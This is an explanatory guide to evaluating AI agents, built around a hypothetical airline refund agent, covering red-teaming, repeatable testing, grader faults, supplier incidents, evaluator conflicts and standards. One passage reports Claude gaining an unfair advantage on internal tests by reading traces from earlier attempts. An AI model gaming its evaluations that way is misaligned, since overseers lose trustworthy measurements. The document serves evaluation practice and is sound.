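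Red-teaming also doesn't have to measure anything, though some of the criticism expects it to. Chouldechova and colleagues, who strongly criticise success rates, accept that much red-teaming serves as an "existence proof". One refund to a stranger's card proves that the agent can make that payment, and the airline should repair the fault whether it happens once in ten requests or once in ten thousand.

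In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar describe red-teaming as a good starting point for generating ideas about how a system may fail. They think benchmarks work better later, once a team knows what it needs to measure and why. They compare the industry's reliance on benchmarks to installing useless analytics on a product. Both lead organisations called Humane Intelligence that carry out or support evaluations. Their article is an opinion piece and doesn't compare teams that began with red-teaming to those that began with benchmarks.

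For the airline, though, the order makes sense. In a few days with a prototype, the red team might find that separated couples who share a booking are a serious problem, and the experts could then include them among the 200 cases from the start. An early round isn't enough, because people who want money from the airline will keep inventing new approaches after release. The airline should bring the red team back before release and after any major change, and run the fixed test in between.

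## Which features of an evaluation tool make testing repeatable?

Testing is repeatable when an organisation can run the same cases under the same conditions after every change, and can tell from its records what differed between two runs. The features that help most are versioned cases, test environments that reset, repeated runs and complete logs. No tool can make a model hosted by an outside provider give the same answer every time, so the organisation has to compare pass rates over several runs instead of single outputs.

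### Three kinds of repetition

People use "repeatable" for three different things:

- Repeating a run: the airline tests the same agent twice on the same cases with the same set-up. Any difference between the results is noise.
- Reproducing a result elsewhere: an auditor tests the agent on other computers and gets about the same pass rate. This is only possible if the airline kept good records.
- Repeating the process: the airline runs a regression test after changing the agent. The outputs ought to differ, and the airline wants to know whether they got worse.

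When the airline can't repeat a test run, it can often still repeat the process. For example, if the supplier has withdrawn the model tested last year, the airline can test the replacement on the same cases.

### Why the same request can get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and at temperature zero the software picks the one with the highest score. The same request should therefore always produce the same reply, but it often doesn't.

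Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of this variation to the way servers group requests. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. To save time, a server processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers. The airline's request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the service. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then builds on a different token.

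The lab gave a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

In a November 2026 experiment, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's token choices when it processed inputs alone and in batches of 32. The model chose a different token in 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where its top two candidates were almost tied. If every step carried the same independent risk, a 300-token reply would have a 43% chance of changing somewhere, though many of these changes affect only the wording. A quick check at one input length can miss the problem, because in one set-up batch size affected the results for inputs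 of 256 tokens but not for inputs of 512.

Engineers can remove this source of variation by making the chips add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 of the lab's answers were identical. In a separate speed test, it increased the time for a workload from 26 seconds to 42. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) therefore treats exact repetition as an engineering problem and not a fundamental limit. But an airline that rents its model usually can't make the change, because the supplier controls the servers. Setting the random seed doesn't remove this variation either, because a seed controls only the random choice of tokens, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out.

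Agents' results also vary with the computers they run on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with six different allowances of computing resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it made the test easier by letting the agent use methods that tight limits had ruled out.

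A refund agent needs little memory, but time limits could have a similar effect. If the test allows 60 seconds per reply and the airline's chat window allows 20, the agent may pass cases that it would fail with real passengers.

### What to record

Pan, Hong and Xie argue that results support a claim only about the exact configuration tested. They recommend documenting every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow, and retesting whatever it affects. For the airline, that means recording at least the following for each run:

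| Record | What it includes | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, and the service that supplies it | Blaming the airline's own edit for a supplier's update |
| Instructions | The full text, with a version number | Being unable to restore the old wording |
| Tools | Versions, and the descriptions the model reads | Mistaking a renamed field for a worse model |
| Data | A frozen copy of the bookings and fare rules | Marking answers against a policy that has since changed |
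| Scaffold | Version of the code and its software packages | Missing an effect of a routine software update |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, time limits, runs per case | Comparing two tests of different difficulty |
| Grader | Model, rubric and reference answers | Mistaking a stricter grader for a worse agent |
| Cost and time | Tokens, money and seconds per case | Overlooking a version that scores the same but costs twice as much |

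*Inspect*, a free tool that the UK AI Security Institute develops with Meridian Labs, records much of this automatically. *inspect_ai.log* lists the fields, which include the version of the code, whether it had uncommitted changes, the software packages, the graders, and any settings changed during the run.

By default, Inspect saves the raw messages to and from the supplier's API only for the first few calls and for errors, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, but the user can choose to save them all. It also saves the supplier's identification number for most requests, so the airline could ask the supplier about a particular bad reply.

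The record should also include the version of the evaluation tool. For example, in one update to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute fixed a bug that had made some damaged logs look empty.

### One change to the refund agent's instructions

Suppose passengers complain that the agent's replies are too long, so a developer adds a sentence to its instructions: "Keep replies under 60 words."

The evaluation tool saves the instructions with the new sentence as a new version. It then runs the old and new instructions on the same day, with the same versions of the model and the developers' 140 cases. If the airline compared today's results with last month's, it might mistake a corrected answer key or a supplier's update for an effect of the new sentence.

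Each run starts with a fresh copy of the booking database. Without the reset, the agent might correctly pay a refund on the first run, then correctly refuse on the second because the passenger already has her money. The test would count that refusal as a failure. Leftover files can also make an agent look better than it is. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the history left by earlier attempts.

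The tool runs every case five times with each version, for 700 runs per version. The old version passes 616 (88%) and the new one passes 602 (86%). The new version does as well or slightly better on most kinds of request, but passes on part-used tickets fall from 84 to 63 out of 105 runs. Five cases account for that whole drop. The old version passes all 25 runs of these cases and the new one passes only four, so ordinary variation between runs is very unlikely to explain the drop.

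The traces for these cases show that the agent still looks up both flights and works out the right amount. But its replies no longer explain why the passenger isn't owed the full fare. Without the traces, the developer might have spent days looking for a fault in the refund calculation.

The developer suspects that the model grader is too harsh on short replies. The tool puts the 21 failed replies in a review queue, where experts mark them without seeing which version wrote them. The experts agree with the grader on 19. In the other two, the agent did give the reason, but in a few unusual words. The airline corrects the rubric and has the grader re-mark the saved replies from both versions. If the airline had run the agent again, it would have got new replies, and nobody could have told whether a change in the score came from the grader or the agent.

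Faulty graders can distort results much more than this. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on another benchmark, CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after engineers repaired several such faults and used a less restrictive scaffold.

The tool also has to separate wrong answers from technical failures. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* distinguishes between a model that answers wrongly, a test that breaks (for example, because an API fails) and a grader that returns no verdict. If the airline counted all three as failures, an outage in its test copy of the booking system would make the agent look worse than it is. If it dropped every broken run, it could miss that an agent often crashes the system.

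The new version then goes through the release gate, an automatic check that blocks a version until it meets conditions fixed in advance. The airline's gate limits the fall for each kind of request as well as the fall in the total, so it blocks this version. A gate that checked only the total, and allowed it to fall by two points, would let the version through. The developer changes the sentence to "Keep replies short, but always give the amount and the reason for it", and the results for part-used tickets recover. Someone outside the team then runs the 60 held-back cases before the release.

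A gate should still allow no unacceptable outcomes, but it can't sensibly require every case to pass. Suppose the airline has 100 regression cases and the agent passes each one 99% of the time. An unchanged agent would pass all 100 in only 37% of attempts, and developers would soon learn to override the gate. If the gate allows three failures, it will wrongly block an unchanged agent about 2% of the time.

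The new version first goes to 5% of passengers. Each week the tool draws a random sample of live conversations and adds those that ended in a complaint or a handover to staff. Experts have to mark these conversations because live requests come without a correct answer. They find that the shorter replies no longer mention that a refund takes ten days, so passengers write again to ask where their money is. None of the 200 cases covered this, so an expert writes a new one, and the airline runs the current agent on it as a baseline for later versions.

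Access control and audit records protect the testing process from the people who run it. Only a few staff can read the held-back cases or passengers' data, and a developer acting alone can't change an expected answer or a pass mark. When someone corrects a score through Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the old score and records who changed it and why. Without such a record, a manager could relax a rule just before a release and nobody could show it afterwards.

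### When the supplier changes something

An airline can follow this procedure and still have its agent get worse because of something the supplier did. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how faults in the company's servers lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic across its servers. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies.

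Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations and had released changes to small groups first, but these checks missed the problem. Anthropic says this was because its evaluations were too noisy and Claude often recovers from a single mistake. It discovered the problem through users' complaints, though at first it found these hard to tell apart from the complaints it usually receives.

Fixing the model version would not have protected the airline, because the fault was in the servers. Its own test would probably have missed the early stage. If each case counts as one request, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would affect one or two of 200 cases. At 16% it would affect about 32, and if half of those failed as a result, the score would fall by eight points. The airline would notice that drop only if it ran the test that day. Anthropic responded by deciding to run quality evaluations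 continuously on its live systems, and the airline could do the same on a small scale by running 50 cases every night.

Companies using the same model can also get different results depending on which cloud service they use to reach it. The same fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud service and under 0.0004% through Google's.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes to its programming tool in March and April 2026. This time neither the servers nor the API was at fault:

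- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to make the tool faster. Its tests had shown a slight loss of quality, which it accepted. It reversed the decision on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the tool went on clearing it at every turn, and Claude became forgetful. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test.
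- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it.

These are the company's own accounts, which outsiders can't fully check, but they are unusually specific about what its tests missed. They also suggest cases for the airline, such as a passenger who returns to the chat after an hour, which would test for the second kind of fault. For the third kind, Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the tool's main instructions, and removes lines one at a time to see the effect of each.

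LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) says that Anthropic "silently degraded" Claude Code for seven weeks, and argues that developers need a warning during an incident, not an explanation weeks later. Anthropic announced the first change inside the product, so "silently" is too strong for that one. But the criticism is fair for the other two changes, and is a good reason for customers to run their own checks.

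Customers can also try to detect a change of model from outside. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites research that compares outputs to check whether a supplier has switched to a cheaper or less precise version. Outputs can vary even at temperature zero, so one changed reply is weak evidence, and the airline would need to compare many replies.

### Research tools and commercial platforms

Research tools mainly run prepared tests under controlled conditions. Commercial platforms usually run such tests and also monitor live use. The two groups overlap, and many teams use several tools or write their own.

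Inspect gives every test case its own sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent can't affect other cases. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Orchestration* describes similar isolation in the company's evaluation software, where each problem has separate files, network and processes. Harbor also runs agents in isolated environments and adds a standard format for tasks and graders, according to Anthropic's guide.

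Inspect leaves some important choices to the user. The UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* warns that the name of a software image, the template for a sandbox, can refer to different contents after an update, so users who want the contents to stay the same have to specify the exact image. Inspect blocks internet access from the sandbox by default, but a team that supplies its own configuration has to include that setting to keep the protection. In Inspect's standard function for checking facts, the model under test grades its own answers unless the user names another grader. The logs are files, so the airline has to control who can read or change them through its own storage system.

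Among the commercial platforms, Braintrust combines prepared tests, monitoring and experiment tracking, according to Anthropic's guide. LangSmith has traces, dataset management, and tests on both prepared cases and live traffic, and it is closely integrated with LangChain's other software. An airline would also need to check where a platform stores passengers' conversations. Braintrust has hosted and hybrid versions, and a company can run Langfuse, which is similar to LangSmith, on its own computers.

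All the tools whose documentation covers re-marking can apply a new grader to saved outputs, but they handle it differently. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow* explains that Inspect users can add the new marks to the old ones or replace them, which deletes the old results. Weights & Biases' *Rescore Evaluation* says that the company's platform, Weave, creates a new evaluation run and keeps the original outputs' identification numbers. Braintrust's *How to rerun experiments with updated scorers* tells the user to tick the rows to re-mark. This is convenient for checking a few odd results, but re-marking just the failures can only raise a team's score. The airline should re-mark every output from both versions and keep the old marks.

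How a tool summarises repeated runs also matters. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* gives an example in which each case is run five times and the results are reported as both an average and pass@5, which counts a case as passed if at least one run succeeds. Pass@5 would overstate the reliability of a refund agent, because a passenger who receives the wrong amount doesn't benefit from four other runs that might have gone better.

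### What the tools leave to people

A tool can make a bad test repeatable too. If the answer key is wrong about a fare rule, every run will reward the agent for the same mistake. Anthropic similarly considers evaluation frameworks only as good as the tasks that teams run through them, and advises teams to choose a framework quickly and spend their effort on test cases and graders.

A tool also cannot decide what matters or set the pass mark. Before Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort, its tests correctly showed a small loss of quality and a large gain in speed. The company misjudged which of these its users cared about more, and better software would not have corrected that. The airline's gate can measure how many explanations get worse when replies get shorter, but someone at the airline has to decide how many unclear refusals to accept in exchange for replies that passengers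 will read.

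## Who can check a supplier's claims, and what evidence do standards ask for?

Commercial evaluators, researchers and government agencies can check how well a supplier's model does on standard tasks, but usually only the buyer can check how well a system does the buyer's own work. To meet official standards, an organisation mostly has to show that it tests its systems properly. Few standards set a minimum level of performance, so a supplier can comply with one and still sell an agent that makes too many mistakes with refunds.

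### What commercial evaluators sell

Vals AI tests models on tasks from fields such as law, finance and medicine. It publishes the scores and sells private testing. According to Sacra's *Vals AI*, a profile written for investors, the public scores bring press coverage and trust, which help the company sell its private tests. Customers build test suites from their own cases and can run them after every change to their code. Sacra lists AI developers, banks and hospital systems among the customers.

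Artificial Analysis, which runs the legal and office-work tests described earlier, charges $417 a month per seat for data and reports, according to its *Access the world's leading insights on AI*. It also works for the companies it ranks. Its *Q3 2025 State of AI Highlights Report* advertises "AI Launch Support", which offers developers performance metrics, brand assets and independent validation for a new release.

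Arena, formerly LMArena, shows users answers from two unnamed models and ranks models by the users' votes. Its paid service gives developers and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform with those users. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the service was earning revenue at an annual rate of $100 million, up from $30 million in December. Customers pay for what they use, so that rate may not last.

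An airline that buys a finished customer-service agent should look for a test of the product itself. Vals AI tests models, agents and finished products separately. When it tests models, it uses a fixed scaffold so that differences in scores come from the model. But its product tests cover applications such as legal research tools, so they are little help in judging how well an airline's agent handles refunds.

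Published margins of error also need careful reading. Vals AI reports a standard error with each score, but what it measures depends on how many times Vals AI ran the benchmark. The standard error reflects the choice of questions if there was one run, but only the variation in the total between runs if there were several (currently three). If a model scores 80%, 81% and 82% on three runs of the same 100 questions, the standard error over runs is 1 / √3, or about 0.6 points. The error from the choice of questions could be nearly 4 points if the model gets mostly the same questions right each time. A buyer who sees only the 0.6 might treat a two-point lead as real when another 100 questions could well reverse it.

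### Open tests and sealed tests

Anyone can check an open test, as two groups of researchers did with τ-bench's airline tasks, but its questions can end up in a model's training data.

A sealed test, whose questions stay private, is much harder for a model to learn. But if half the answers in its answer key are wrong, only the evaluator can find out, and a company that sells evaluations has little reason to publicise the problem. The questions also aren't completely private, because an evaluator who tests a model through the supplier's API has to send them to the supplier's servers. A contract can forbid the supplier to keep them, but outsiders can't check whether the supplier complies.

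Vals AI tries to get some of the benefits of both by dividing most of its private benchmarks into three sets:

- A small public set shows everyone what the questions look like.
- A larger private set is for sale to companies, which can use it for their own testing. Vals AI provides statistical evidence that scores on this set are correlated with scores on the test set.
- The test set stays private at all times, and only this set produces the published scores.

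The licensed set is useful to an honest developer, but it also gives paying customers many practice questions whose results predict the final score. A developer could tune its model on them and raise its published score without seeing a test question. A buyer comparing two models would want to know whether only one developer had bought the practice set, even though tuning on it isn't contamination in the usual sense.

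NIST launched a public programme of sealed tests in July 2026, called the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). It works roughly like this:

1. Researchers or other experts give NIST a dataset that developers haven't seen, with a task to perform on it.
2. NIST sets the metric and the rules for taking part.
3. Developers volunteer models that can work with the programme's software.
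4. NIST runs the models on the same hidden data, scores them in the same way and publishes the results.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the program aims partly to stop developers from optimising for known benchmarks. Its first three tasks involve quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos.

NIST doesn't sell its scores, so AITE avoids the main commercial conflict of interest. Outsiders still have to trust that the hidden answers are right. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can stay away. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, and say that a published result isn't an endorsement.

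AITE accepts very few outside tests and models in its first phase, but NIST plans three larger phases. In a later phase, the airline might be able to contribute refund cases and learn how the leading models do on them without running the test itself.

An evaluator can make a secret test easier to trust by publishing it once it is no longer used, as exam boards do with old papers. Outsiders could then find faulty questions, though too late to help anyone who had already bought a model because of its score.

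### When evaluators depend on the companies they rank

Vals AI argues that AI has become a huge market without the independent measurement institutions that finance and healthcare have. Finance is a mixed precedent. Bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and before the 2008 financial crisis those agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed.

Reputation gives evaluators a reason not to favour customers because, as their defenders usually argue, one exposed favour would lose them more than any customer pays. But it only deters favours that outsiders can detect, so it is a stronger safeguard for an open test than for a sealed one.

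The best-known dispute is about Arena. According to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*, the company worked with developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic when it began looking for revenue. In April 2025 a group of competitors published a paper alleging that this work helped those developers game the rankings, which Arena vehemently denied.

The critics mainly complained that a developer could test several unreleased versions in private and publish only the best result. That would distort a ranking even if every vote were honest. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good versions, and chance typically moves each measured rating by about 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will, on average, be about 15 points too high. The advantage disappears if the leaderboard discards the private votes and rates the released version on new ones.

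Secrecy about funding has caused trouble too. The research institute Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a leading mathematics benchmark, in partnership with OpenAI. When OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024, many of the mathematicians who had written questions didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch later acknowledged that it should have been more open, and said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems and solutions. Outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI kept to that agreement, though it may well have. Epoch now states on its website that it receives money from organisations that work on AI.

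Shared investors are a weaker kind of conflict of interest. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in both AI developers and companies that evaluate AI. It led a $40 million investment in Vals AI in August 2026, according to Vals AI's chief executive (Krishnan, 2026, *Series A*). It also took part in Arena's $150 million round in January, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). There is no evidence that having a shared investor has changed a score.

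AI developers have also bought companies that make evaluation tools, or hired their staff. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes an open-source tool for testing and red-teaming. In August 2025 Anthropic hired the founders and much of the team of Humanloop, which also made evaluation tools, without buying its software.

Owning a tool doesn't let a developer change a customer's scores unnoticed, especially if the code is open. If the airline uses such a tool to compare suppliers, it still shouldn't let the owner's model mark the answers, since models tend to favour their own work, or store the held-back cases on the owner's servers. It should also keep its cases in a format that other tools can read, in case the owner closes the tool. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that OpenAI scheduled its hosted Evals tool to close on 30 November 2026, so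 users had to move their tests.

Some outside evaluators now work inside the developers they assess. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations examining its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Embedded assessors can see much more than the public can, but OpenAI controls their access. The protocols for the assessments cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. An airline that hires an auditor for its refund agent could cover the same subjects in the contract.

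### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026 NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, a document on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. It is for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or evaluate AI. Its three parts cover choosing an objective and a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period closed on 31 March. In early December NIST's list of updates included no final version, though the list omits some NIST publications.

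The draft doesn't cover how the airline should design a complete assessment. NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework is meant for that. A companion report to the draft, AI 800-3, covers the statistics in more depth.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by the researchers behind the reliability metrics described earlier, objects that the draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It calls for repeated runs to be a basic requirement. It also asks evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity, release transcripts, and state whether a result is good enough for an agent that acts alone or only for one whose work a person reviews.

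The comment adds that a faulty answer key can distort measures of confidence even more than it distorts accuracy, because an agent that solves a task and is rightly confident will look overconfident if the key is wrong. When the researchers removed the tasks with known errors from τ-bench, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

They are recommending their own framework. Five runs also cost about five times as much as one, and single runs may be enough for a first shortlist of models.

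NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which the National Fair Housing Alliance signed with 17 other civil-rights and civil-society groups, raises a different objection, that a well-run evaluation can miss discrimination if nobody included it among the objectives. The alliance concluded this after testing whether several language models that recommended houses to buyers steered them by race. It also concluded that the most important decision is what to measure. The groups ask for two kinds of test. One checks whether a system treats otherwise identical people differently because of race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. The other checks whether its results are worse for one group overall.

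An average can hide poor results for one group. Suppose the airline's refund agent handles 76% of requests correctly when they are written in imperfect English, and 96% of all others. If imperfect English accounts for 10% of requests, the overall accuracy is still 94% (0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 76 = 94). The airline can check for such differences by sending the agent the same request in several styles and under different names, and reporting the results separately.

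People who checked the raw data from the alliance's own test found invented answers and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed. The team also worried that a supplier might withdraw its grading model, which would break the evaluation. The groups therefore ask for human review, monitoring after release and a plan for replacing the grader.

NIST could fairly reply that a guide to automated benchmarks can't cover everything. NIST discusses monitoring separately, in AI 800-4, and expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. The complaint about objectives is harder to dismiss, because the first part of the draft is about choosing them.

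A second document, which Singapore's AI Safety Institute hosts, appeared in July 2026. The ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science produced it together, and AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls it the network's first best-practice guidance. The guidance is mainly for outside evaluators who run existing tests.

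Much of its advice is about the work an evaluator does to get a model to perform well, such as rewording prompts. The evaluator should divide the questions into three sets that don't overlap: two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. The network says that tuning on the questions used for the final score is among the most common and consequential mistakes. A buyer should ask how much tuning went into a score, because an airline with one developer may not be able to match a heavily tuned result.

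The guidance also tells evaluators to compare their first results with published scores, looking for signs that a supplier is serving a degraded version of its model. It warns that automatic marking can lead evaluators to favour what is easy for a machine to score.

The document doesn't cover how to build a test, interpret the results or red-team a system, and it covers agent testing only in passing. It also excludes expert assessment of professional work, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and studies of how much AI helps its users. A supplier that followed every recommendation would have a sound benchmark score for a model, but the airline would still have to find out whether the refund agent is good enough.

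### What laws and certificates require

The EU AI Act sets binding rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and the provider must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before release against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, which are similar to acceptance criteria. But the act gives no figure for "appropriate". The provider chooses the thresholds and, for most of the high-risk uses the act lists, also assesses its own compliance.

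These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, because the act's list doesn't include ordinary customer service. The airline would have to meet some high-risk duties if it used AI to screen job applicants.

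The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the act. As the International Network points out, the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test, and external validity means that the result carries over to real conditions. External validity is a demanding requirement, since public benchmarks have seldom met it.

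ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, published in 2023. Auditors can certify that an organisation has policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and documented procedures for testing and monitoring its AI. The standard doesn't set a pass rate for those tests, so a certified supplier could sell an agent that gets one refund in five wrong, if the supplier followed its own procedures in deciding that this was acceptable. The certificate may also cover only part of the company, so the buyer should check its scope.

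Banking supervisors ask for evidence closer to what the airline needs. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's model-risk principles, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold. The authority expects people independent of a model's developers to challenge the model and check that it suits its purpose. If a bank buys a model, the authority expects it to validate its own use of the product and monitor performance against its own outcomes, so a supplier's score isn't enough. The principles are demanding for a small organisation and were written mainly with statistical models in mind, but the airline could adopt the rule about outside suppliers almost unchanged.

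| Document | Status | Evidence about the process | Evidence that the system performs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Stated objective, documented method, qualified claims | A benchmark score, with no required level |
| International best practice | Voluntary | Separate questions for tuning and scoring, full logs, checks on the grader | A benchmark score, usually for a model |
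| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Law, with the high-risk duties postponed | Risk management, tests against thresholds set beforehand | Declared accuracy, at a level the provider chooses |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | Audited policies and test procedures | No required score |
| SS1/23 | Supervisory expectations for some UK banks | Independent validation | Results on the bank's own outcomes |

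Good process is still some evidence, because a supplier that keeps logs and sets thresholds in advance is more likely to notice a fault and be able to explain it afterwards. Large buyers can also arrange their own tests. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support AI evaluation during procurement.

### What to ask about a reported score

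Suppose a supplier tells the airline that its agent "resolves 96% of refund requests". The airline can ask:

1. What did you test? The answer should name the version, and explain whether the test covered a model, an agent in a test scaffold or the product on sale.
2. What counts as resolved, and what did you leave out? If the supplier tested 600 requests, excluded 150 that the agent handed to staff, and counted 432 of the other 450 as resolved, it can report 96%. The agent resolved 72% of all the requests by itself.
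3. Where did the cases come from, and who approved the answers? Cases from a hotel chain may contain no part-used tickets.
4. Could the model or its developers have seen the cases or close copies of them? This includes practice sets bought from the evaluator.
5. Who ran the test, who paid for it, and how many versions did you try before this one?
6. Who marked the answers? If a model did, how many of the bad answers did it catch when experts checked its marks?
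7. How many cases and runs were there? Does the margin of error allow for the choice of cases, or only for variation between runs?
8. What were the worst failures, and how do the results differ between kinds of request and groups of passengers?
9. Can we see the traces, and can we run our own cases on the same version?

A supplier may have good reasons to keep its test questions private, but fewer to refuse a trial on the airline's own cases. A trial using dummy bookings and a few dozen old disputes might take a few days, and the airline wouldn't have to rely on anyone else's judgement of which answers are correct. It should choose cases it won't need for later tests, because the supplier will have seen them.
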